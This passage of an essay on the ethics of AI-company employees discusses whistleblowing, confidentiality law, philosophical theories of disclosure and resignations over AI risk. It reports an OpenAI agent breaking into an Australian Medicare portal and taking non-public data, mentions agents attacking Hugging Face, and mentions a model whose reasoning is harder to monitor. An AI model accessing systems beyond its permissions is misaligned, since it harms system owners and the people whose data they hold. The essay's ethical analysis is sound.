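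How much their disagreement should worry her depends on why they disagreed. If experienced investigators and lawyers studied the messages and found no sign that the user was about to act, as OpenAI's account suggests, she has good reason to doubt herself. If the investigators agreed with her and a public relations team overruled them, as the plaintiffs allege, she can learn almost nothing about the danger from the refusal. Outsiders don't yet know which account is closer to the truth, but a reviewer who was there might have known.

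Before she calls, she can ask for the decision in writing with reasons, take it to someone more senior, or ask for an outside expert to read the messages. She can also suggest that the company ask the police for a welfare check, which is less threatening than reporting a crime. If the user has named a victim or a date, there may be no time for most of this, and then she should call. Otherwise, she should give the company a real chance to change its mind, but she shouldn't wait weeks.

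### What could they know in June 2025?

Anyone who judges the decision now already knows how it ended, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told another group that the city had gone without the precaution and a flood had happened, then asked whether the city had been negligent. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution, but most of the second group thought the city had been negligent to go without it.

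In June 2025, OpenAI's staff had several days of messages from a user about gun violence. If Mother Jones is right, some were about an attack on a real mall. According to British Columbia, the company also had the user's name, email address and approximate location. The staff couldn't have known that she would open a second account or attack a school. They probably didn't know that she had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a mall on the gaming platform Roblox.

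Hindsight can mislead in OpenAI's favour as well. Its lawyers say that her use of ChatGPT fell from about thirty messages a day to about three from November 2025, but nobody deciding in June could have known that. Her messages also never mentioned the school, which is unsurprising and would not have reassured people who were reading about a mall.

Altman wrote in April that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities. People can properly apologise for a reasonable decision that turned out terribly, so his apology doesn't prove that the reviewers misapplied the threshold. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today is better evidence that the old criteria were too strict, because the company says it began revising them months earlier. But she also wrote it knowing what had happened. A fairer test would mix the June messages with those of similar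 users who harmed nobody, and give them all to threat assessors who had never heard of the case.

On the public evidence so far, OpenAI's decision is harder to defend than the silence of the staff who disagreed with it. The company could probably have reported the user lawfully and at little risk to itself, and some of the people who had read the messages were urging it to. An employee who went to the police alone would have risked her job over a user who had reportedly named a place but, as far as anyone has shown, no date, so it is hard to say that she had to do it. But if an employee had pressed the case, lost, and then called the RCMP, few people would think the call was wrong, and it would have been reasonable to think it acceptable even if no attack had followed. The full chat records could change this assessment in either direction.

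### The Medicare portal

A company may also be slow to warn someone when the company itself caused the harm. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

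OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

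None of these accounts mentions a rule that forbade staff to tell the agency. But suppose managers had told a security engineer in mid-August to say nothing until the investigation was complete. She would have had much less reason to defer than the reviewer in the Tumbler Ridge case. A warning would not have exposed a user's private thoughts or put an innocent person at risk of a police raid. The agency was the victim, and the agent had not needed a password to get in, so anyone else who found the same flaw might have used it while she stayed silent.

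Her managers could reply that an early report might be wrong, or might leak before the agency had fixed the flaw. Those are good reasons to write to the agency privately and mark the findings as provisional, but not to wait a month. The agency took a day and a half to notice the email and several more days to confirm the flaw, so the extra time would have helped.

The engineer should first ask her managers to send a short notice at once and the details later. If they refused, she could report the flaw herself through Services Australia's public tip-off inbox, without mentioning OpenAI. This would let the agency fix the flaw while revealing less of her employer's confidential information. But the agency would not learn that an intruder had already used the flaw, so it would not know to check what the intruder had taken or left behind.

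## Does confidentiality give way to a danger to the public?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after an inquiry into a leak. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext for punishing them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers. A reviewer who reports a dangerous user to the police reveals one person's messages, but an employee who thinks the company's own work is dangerous may have to reveal what the company is building, which it guards far more closely.

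### The leak inquiry

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

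A later Journal report, which appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of the background. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, to catch misbehavior. Balesni and Korbak had led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability, and all three researchers had been pressing OpenAI to do so.

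Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the source. Security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and METR had brought him in to help with the Hugging Face investigation. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers. They and Greenblatt deny leaking to The Information.

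OpenAI says that the researchers broke clear policies. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in a public letter on 8 October. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR they had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but says this was not its only reason for firing them. It also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it agrees with the recommendations in their letter.

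The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him it had lost trust in him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss a monitoring proposal with Greenblatt and had removed the company's secrets from it. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had needed the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

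The two sides agree that Korbak talked to an outsider on Signal and that Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her. They disagree about whether confidential information left the company, and about whether OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken employees for the same conduct. The researchers could have broken a rule that the company usually ignored, or they could have kept every rule and lost their jobs because investigators misjudged them. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as saying that part of him wishes the cause were a badly run investigation after an exhausting summer.

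OpenAI has not publicly identified a document or message that the three mishandled, so outsiders have only its word. But an employer with good evidence might also stay quiet to avoid a lawsuit or keep the secret out of the news. The company had reason to worry about insiders. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that in October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room.

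The researchers wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. This defence is also limited, because people can follow their team's working norms and still break a written policy, as offshore workers often do. If that happened here, OpenAI was entitled to start enforcing the policy, but it should have told everyone first. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the letter asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. That request is reasonable whoever is right about the dismissals.

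On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and the researchers do not appear to have sued. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages and that nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. All three researchers see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise in September to give outside assessors the same access as employees.

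### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Staff at OpenAI had reason to be suspicious of secrecy rules. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in 2024, the company asked him to promise never to disparage it. He refused, even though this put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

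A promise like that is harder to justify than an ordinary duty of confidentiality. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping its designs from competitors, but a much weaker interest in being free from criticism, especially when the critic reveals no secrets. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Kokotajlo had told people he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, which he could have said without revealing any code.

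In June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", calling for protection for staff who raise concerns within a company or in public (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They did not claim a general right to publish secrets, and accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel if the company had one.

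People who have signed a threatening agreement may go on obeying it even after it is withdrawn. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for OpenAI whistleblowers, thought even senators' demands of the company would not cure the chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

### Who can report what, and to whom?

The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved legal conduct. California and the European Union have since extended whistleblower protections to workers at AI companies, and Congress is considering a bill. The table lists the main provisions and the general California statute, which covers employees in every industry.

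| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | In force since January 2026 |
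| California, Labor Code section 1102.5 | All employees | A breach of state or federal law | Government bodies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate or correct the breach | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | A breach of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |
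| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law on AI, a security vulnerability, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Managers, federal agencies and Congress | Pending |

In each case, the employee needs reasonable grounds for her belief but does not have to be right.

SB 53 protects few people. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, a change that Winshell (2025) criticizes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who runs tests for biological weapons almost certainly qualifies, but a product designer who happens to see the results probably does not. The designer could rely on the general statute if the company had broken its legally required framework, since that would also break SB 53, though not if the release was dangerous but legal.

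Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 because it protects warnings about a danger only if the danger could reach the catastrophic threshold, such as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries. A safety researcher who warned that a model might help someone kill ten people would not be protected on that basis. She would still be protected if she reported a breach of the act, however small the danger. The federal bill would remove the threshold and protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security.

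None of the American laws in the table protects a disclosure to an outside safety group or a newspaper. SB 53 would not have protected Korbak or Balesni if they had given Greenblatt confidential details about Astra, which is the conduct OpenAI says it punished and which they deny. OpenAI says it encourages warnings to managers, and the act might well protect the warnings that Korbak and Balesni gave theirs, if they had good reason to think that a model whose reasoning nobody could read posed a catastrophic danger.

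The researchers might still win under SB 53 if OpenAI had more than one motive. An employee must show that her protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. To do so, OpenAI would have to give a court the explanation it has kept from the public.

The EU Whistleblower Directive goes further on disclosure to the public. An employee may go to the press if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted appropriately in time, usually within three months. She may also do so immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach could be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. An act that defeats the purpose of the rules counts as a breach even if it complies with their wording. An engineer in London or San Francisco can send a report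 to the European AI Office, but she may struggle to use the directive's protections against her employer in a British or American court.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the federal bill was still pending in early November. Senator Chuck Grassley, its Republican sponsor, had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September, and he and a Democratic colleague had proposed adding nearly identical terms to the annual defence bill. If neither attempt succeeds before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate.

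All of these measures protect employees who disclose, but none requires them to. In the American nuclear industry, by contrast, a director or responsible officer who learns of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard must make sure the regulator knows about it, and can be personally fined for knowingly failing to. A similar duty might suit an AI developer's safety officer. For now, the engineer who says nothing breaks no whistleblower law, and whether she ought to speak is a moral question.

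### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George gave the standard answer in *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981) and his textbook *Business Ethics*. He was writing about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He thought Ford's engineers had to raise the danger with their managers but had no duty to tell the public.

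De George held that an employee may go public if:

- the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
- she has reported the danger to her immediate superior;
- she has exhausted the channels inside the company, usually including the board, if her superior did nothing effective.

She *must* go public if, in addition:

- she has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right;
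- she has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

These conditions explain why confidentiality usually takes priority but sometimes gives way. An employee who goes to a newspaper without telling her manager may damage the company over a problem it would have fixed quickly. But if the board has heard her evidence and still plans to sell a car that burns people, the company has little claim to her silence.

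De George's conditions fit AI less well than cars. Ford could count fires, but an AI developer may be deciding whether to accept a small chance of an epidemic. If "will do serious harm" requires near certainty, almost no engineer at an AI company could permissibly warn the public about a catastrophe before it happened. The condition is better read as covering a serious risk of great harm.

The demand for documents is harder to adapt. A company's information rules determine which documents an engineer sees, so the company could keep her from having a duty to speak by redacting the risk assessment. She would also have to copy confidential files before she knew whether she would use them, which would look bad if security officers asked for her phone. It seems fairer to ask what she knows and how she knows it. An engineer who ran the test herself can explain the result to a regulator, who has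 the power to demand the files.

There can also be too little time to exhaust the internal channels before the harm occurs. If a launch is three days away and the board meets next month, emailing the directors today is enough to satisfy the requirement to try those channels first.

### Would silence make her part of it?

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks De George is wrong about where the duty comes from. He makes three objections in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996).

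Davis's first objection concerns the burden on the whistleblower. De George treats her as a kind of good Samaritan who prevents harm to strangers. But we don't normally require people to give up their careers to help strangers, and whistleblowers often lose theirs. De George could reply that his conditions weigh the risk to her against the chance of success. Davis's second objection is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they report, so few of them would have the duty that De George describes.

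Davis also observes that many famous whistleblowers revealed wrongdoing rather than a danger. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against the Challenger launch, became a whistleblower when he testified to the commission investigating the disaster. De George's theory has trouble explaining why he had to speak, since the crew were already dead. Davis argues that Boisjoly had to speak because his employer was misleading the investigators, and he would have become part of the deception by going along with it.

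According to Davis's complicity theory, someone must reveal what she knows to the public, or to a suitable representative of it, if:

- she learned it through her work for an organisation that she voluntarily belongs to;
- she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
- she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she doesn't reveal it;
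- these beliefs are both justified and true.

Davis does not require her to prevent any harm, or even to be likely to. She also doesn't need documents that would convince an outsider, as long as her belief is justified. Her duty is more like the duty to stop taking part in a fraud than the duty to pull a stranger out of a river. That makes the personal sacrifice easier to accept, since we expect people to give up a good salary if they can earn it only by helping to cheat someone.

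The theory suits AI developers, where a safety researcher's work can make a release look more trustworthy than it is. Suppose a researcher's tests found a serious danger and the company publishes a summary that leaves it out. Readers trust the summary partly because she ran the tests, so if she stays quiet, her work helps mislead them. Resigning might not end her complicity, because the company can keep using her results.

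But Davis's theory gives an employee who knows about a danger but has nothing to do with it little reason to report it. A payroll clerk who sees a memo about a plan to hide a test failure contributes almost nothing to the wrong, yet it seems odd to say that he may ignore a threat to thousands of people when one phone call would expose it. De George explains his duty better. Both theories are probably partly right. People have a duty to prevent great harm when they can do so without too great a sacrifice, and a stricter duty not to take part in it.

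Davis requires a whistleblower's beliefs to be true, which has an awkward result. An engineer may study the evidence carefully, conclude that the company is hiding a danger, and still be wrong. On Davis's theory, she never had a duty to speak, although she could not have known this when she had to decide. We can say that she acted reasonably and deserves the protection that whistleblower laws offer, but the company's anger would also be understandable.

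### Codes for people without a licence

Engineers' professional bodies long ago ranked public safety above confidentiality. In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) tells engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the NSPE code requires her to notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The code forbids her to reveal her employer's information without consent, except where the law or the code itself authorises or requires disclosure.

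The society's ethics board requires less of engineers when nobody is in danger. In its Case 82-5, an engineer at a defence company objected to a subcontractor's excessive costs and delays, and his managers rejected his complaints. The board found that he had an ethical right to take the matter further but no duty to do so.

The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, is closer to the work of AI staff. It requires members to report signs of risks that might result in harm. If leaders don't act, the code says it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", but it warns that careless reports can also do harm. It also lets members disclose confidential evidence that someone has broken the law, the code or "organizational regulations", but only to appropriate authorities. A developer's safety rules are presumably organisational regulations,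 so a breach of them could justify disclosure even if the breach was legal.

Most AI researchers have no engineering licence, and many belong to neither society, so the codes may not bind them. A licensing board that can revoke a civil engineer's right to approve bridges can't stop a machine learning researcher from training models.

Davis replies in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) that a profession's code is a convention among its members, which lets each resist pressure to cut corners because they know the others would too. Anyone who presents herself as an engineer benefits from this convention, since people trust engineers more and managers expect them to object. She therefore ought, in fairness, to do her part, whether or not she holds a licence or has joined a society. This argument works fairly well for someone whose job title is "safety engineer", but it is less convincing for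 a physicist whom an AI developer calls a "member of technical staff". AI researchers have no settled convention, and she can't count on her peers to refuse work that she refuses.

The codes are useful evidence even for her. Engineers wrote them after long experience of employers who wanted silence, and the reasons for ranking safety above loyalty don't depend on a licence. She knows things the public can't find out, people rely on her tests, and a mistake could kill someone. If those reasons give a bridge engineer a duty to put safety first, they probably give her one too.

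### A breach that broke no law

Suppose an employee learns that her company released a model without an approval that its voluntary framework requires but its legally required framework doesn't mention. Something similar happened in 2022. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote in a letter to Altman that a version of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India had used GPT-4, then unreleased, before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee reported it.

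The test in India was unlikely to do serious and considerable harm, so by De George's conditions the former employee should not have gone public. That seems too strict. Disclosing that a board had not approved a test reveals nothing a competitor could use, and the public has an interest in knowing whether companies follow the safety procedures they advertise. De George's requirement of serious harm makes more sense for disclosures that expose valuable secrets.

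The leak about Astra was harder to justify for the opposite reason. The technique reportedly made the model more powerful and harder to monitor, so anyone who warned outsiders about it in detail would also help competitors copy it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused but worried that it could start a race to build models nobody could monitor. So a confidentiality rule can also be a safety rule. An employee worried about such a technique should describe the danger and leave out the design if she can, as Balesni says he did. She should take the technical details only to someone with the power to act on them.

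She should first report the missing approval inside the company. Its reporting channel exists for this kind of breach, and the board may not know what the executives did. If the board does nothing, the ACM's exception for broken organisational rules lets her tell an appropriate authority, but it isn't obvious who that is. A regulator that enforces only the law may have no power over a voluntary promise.

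SB 53 would protect her report to the attorney general in two situations. If her job covers safety risks and she reasonably believes that the unapproved model poses a catastrophic danger, she can report the danger even though the company broke no law. And if the company falsely claims in public to have obtained the approval, she can report a probable breach of SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Davis's theory also supports reporting in the second situation if she helped to write the statement or supplied the results behind it, because keeping quiet would make her part of the deception.

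If the company has an outside assessor, staff might find it easier to approach than a regulator. Apollo Research, which is assessing OpenAI's models, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These terms, which Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo's announcement, protect the company against rumours without letting it suppress a finding completely. But a breach of governance rules may fall outside the agreed assessment, and Wang has said she worries that staff will be too afraid to tell the assessors what is really going on.

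Wiblin goes further in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, arguing that staff should object loudly, and sometimes quit and speak publicly, because AI is moving faster than governments can respond. His argument is strongest when a launch is close and the danger is serious. It is weaker when the problem is a missing signature on a model that has already proved harmless, because an employee who resigns over that can't object to the next release from inside the company.

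So she may tell the public about the missing approval if the board has ignored her, provided she reveals only the breach and not the model's design. She has a duty to tell someone outside the company only if the danger is serious or her own work is helping the company mislead people. If the company has said nothing false and nobody was at risk, she could report the breach to the board, keep a record of the report, and go back to work without failing anyone.

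## If building the system is itself wrong, do its safety rules still bind?

An employee may decide that her company follows its safety rules well enough but shouldn't be building the system at all. Rules for doing something carefully can then seem irrelevant. Philosophers discussed this puzzle before AI developers wrote safety rules, using the example of a considerate murderer.

### Gentle murder

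James Forrester's "Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan" (1984) starts from two rules. Smith must not murder Jones. But if Smith does murder Jones, he must do it gently, because a cruel murder is worse. Both rules seem harmless, but combined with the ordinary logic of duty, they imply that Smith must murder Jones.

Let $O$ mean "it is obligatory that", $M$ "Smith murders Jones" and $G$ "Smith murders Jones gently". Joaquin, in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023), derives the contradiction in steps much like these:

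1. $O(\neg M)$: Smith must not murder Jones.
2. $M \rightarrow O(G)$: if he murders Jones, he must do it gently.
3. $M$: he murders Jones.
4. $O(G)$: so he must murder Jones gently (from 2 and 3).
5. $G \rightarrow M$: to murder someone gently is, as a matter of logic, to murder him.
6. $O(M)$: so he must murder Jones, because anyone who must do something must also do whatever it logically involves.

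Line 6 contradicts line 1, because in the standard logic of duty no one can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it.

The same steps work for an AI developer. Suppose a company must not build a certain system, but if it does, it must test the system thoroughly as it builds it. If the company goes ahead, it must build the system with thorough tests, and so it must build the system. By this reasoning, admitting that a careful developer is better than a careless one would prove that the developer has a duty to carry on.

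In an older version of the puzzle, which is easier to answer, the good Samaritan ought to help a man whom robbers have wounded. He can't do that unless there has been a robbery, but it doesn't follow that there ought to have been one, because the robbery only identifies the man he ought to help. Forrester used the adverb "gently" to block this answer, because Smith can't murder Jones gently without murdering him.

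The second rule is too weak if we reword it in the wide-scope form that came up with Enoch's requests, $O(M \rightarrow G)$: it is obligatory that, if Smith murders Jones, he does it gently. This rewording stops the argument at line 4, but Smith satisfies it by not murdering Jones, and in the same way he satisfies "if Smith murders Jones, he does it cruelly". In the standard logic, both obligations follow from the duty not to murder. So the reworded rule can't explain why gentleness is better than cruelty, or why a company that builds the system should test it.

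Philosophers call a duty that applies only when someone breaks another duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. Roderick Chisholm was one of the first to study them, in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups proposed solutions to the paradox by what they change, such as the meaning of "obligatory", the meaning of "if", or the treatment of actions and time.

### The best of what is left

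The standard repair, which goes back to the logician Bengt Hansson (1969), treats a conditional duty as a separate kind of duty, not as a plain duty with an "if" in front. It starts from a ranking of outcomes:

$$O(A \mid B) \text{ is true when all the best } B\text{-outcomes are } A\text{-outcomes.}$$

You must do A, given B, when you do A in all the best outcomes in which B happens. You have a plain duty to do A only if you do A in all the best outcomes overall. In the best outcomes in which Smith murders Jones, he does it gently, so he must be gentle, given that he murders him. But in the best outcomes overall, he murders nobody. This is true even if he is going to murder Jones, so the conditional duty never becomes a plain duty to murder Jones gently.

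Suppose two engineers on the launch team, Lena and Sam, disagree about whether someone in their position should work at the company. Both score the options by everything that matters morally, including promises and the danger to strangers.

| | Leaving | Staying and following the rules | Staying and breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena's ranking | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Sam's ranking | 50 | 100 | 0 |

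Lena and Sam both rank following the rules as the best outcome if an engineer stays, so they agree that she must follow the rules, given that she stays. But Lena ranks leaving as the best outcome overall, while Sam ranks staying and following the rules as the best. So an engineer must follow the rules, all things considered, only if Sam is right. If Lena is right, the engineer must leave.

Lena can insist on the rules without endorsing the project. Similarly, opponents of AI development can ask a company for better tests without conceding that building the system is acceptable, though they sometimes worry that asking concedes this. The company can't cite its record of following its rules to show that Lena is wrong about the project.

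People want to tell Smith to be gentle, but the repaired definition implies only that gentleness is best if he commits murder. In 1975 Patricia Greenspan suggested that a conditional duty becomes unconditional once the person can no longer avoid the condition. While Smith can still put down the knife, his duty is to put it down. But a surgeon who has started an operation she should have refused can't undo the incision, so she has an unconditional duty to close the wound.

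Staff at AI developers can find themselves in the surgeon's position. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, somebody has to guard its weights, even if an engineer resigns. If she is the only person on duty who can guard them, she must do it tonight, even if she should have left last year and should leave next week.

### People who agree about the danger

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In his resignation thread, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake. He thought that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

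Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared it would. His main objection would apply even to a company that followed all its own rules, because he thinks a private company shouldn't be making this decision at all.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, replied publicly that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger did not resign. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, takes him to accept the argument, which Coxon rejected, that a company that stops hands the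 lead to whoever worries least. According to Caras y Caretas' *Investigador de Anthropic renunció porque la IA “podría matarnos a todos”*, Hubinger added that he thought the risk from current models was low, but that he was worried about a superintelligence that might come from AI systems improving themselves.

Believing in a 10 per cent chance of extinction does not by itself mean that an employee must leave. The ranking compares what happens if she leaves with what happens if she stays, and the danger may be almost the same either way. If Anthropic could replace Coxon in a month, his absence from the training team changed very little. His public warning may have changed more, since MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that it reached more than 100 million people overnight.

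This comparison covers only consequences. Someone could also object to taking part in a gamble with other people's lives, even if it will go ahead without her. That would give her a reason to leave however easily the company could replace her. The reason seems real, but it is hard to say how much it weighs against a good chance of making the system safer from inside.

Coxon asked researchers whether they should keep working without objecting because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He did not tell everyone else to quit, and researchers can call for different conditions while keeping their jobs.

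David Robinson's case against OpenAI is closer to a complaint about how the company manages danger. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had spent three and a half years there, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve launches. His essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in The Atlantic in October 2026. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes passages in which he blamed a culture that starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds significantly more capable systems.

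That last demand is itself a conditional duty. If companies build such systems, they must do the science first. The science doesn't exist yet, so for now a company can comply only by not building the systems. OpenAI answered that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

By contrast, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy since 2019, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. According to a summary posted under his announcement, he saw substantial existential risks and supported restraint in making AI more capable, and he thought, with some uncertainty, that a job inside a leading company might be his best way to make AI safer.

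A person can consistently think that the industry should slow down and that, since it isn't, she does the most good inside it. Like the duty to murder gently, the second claim is about the best remaining option, and it doesn't imply that the industry is right to carry on. This reasoning is easy to abuse. An employee can treat the industry's conduct as given when she decides where to work, but not when she has a real chance to change it, such as when her managers ask her whether to train the next model.

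### When she may leave and may stay

Lena's and Sam's rankings imply that people have a duty to do whatever is best. Most people would allow more room than this. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, but few would say that everyone who shares his fears must make the same sacrifice, or that someone with a sick child must take a demanding job on a safety team because she would be good at it.

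Joe Horton's "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) presents a puzzle about optional sacrifices. Two children are in danger, and you can do nothing, save one by losing your arms, or save both by losing your arms. Doing nothing seems permissible, because nobody has to give up their arms. Saving only one seems wrong, because you could save the other with no further sacrifice. So if you aren't going to save both, it seems that you ought to save neither, since that is the only permissible option left. That conclusion is absurd, because it tells you to abandon a child you would otherwise have saved.

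A milder case has the same structure. An engineer is on holiday when two models need urgent tests that only she can run. She is allowed to stay on holiday. If she flies back, she can test both models in one night, and it would be wrong to test only one and go to bed early. But surely it doesn't follow that she should stay on holiday and test neither if she isn't going to test both.

Horton answers that the sacrifice excuses only someone who is unwilling to make it. If the engineer is prepared to give up her holiday to test one model, she can't cite the holiday as her reason for testing neither, and she ought to test both. In *All or nothing but if not all next best or nothing*, Theron Pummer instead keeps both of the original claims and adds conditional permissions. Testing only one model is wrong, but if she isn't going to test both, she may test one or neither. Pummer's answer fits the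 example better because it applies even to an engineer who hasn't decided what she is willing to give up.

So an employee can be free to leave or stay and still be bound by the rules if she stays. To allow for this, the definition of a conditional duty needs a small change. She must do A, given B, if every *permissible* way of doing B includes doing A. If no way of doing B is permissible, she must do A, given B, if all the least bad ways include it.

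"Follow the rules or quit" is good advice only in some cases. If an engineer stays, completes nine of the ten required tests and tells everyone about the missing one, she may do much more good than if she quit. This resembles saving one child, and it would be silly to prefer that she quit. But if she runs nine tests and signs for ten, other people rely on a test that nobody ran. On both rankings in the table, quitting is better than doing this.

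### When she expects the rule to give way

Someone who accepts Sam's ranking may still doubt that her managers will let her follow the rules. She may expect someone senior to waive the test as soon as a launch runs late. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discuss a related case in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review, because nobody is better qualified. But if he accepts, he will never write it, whereas if he declines, the editor will find someone who will.

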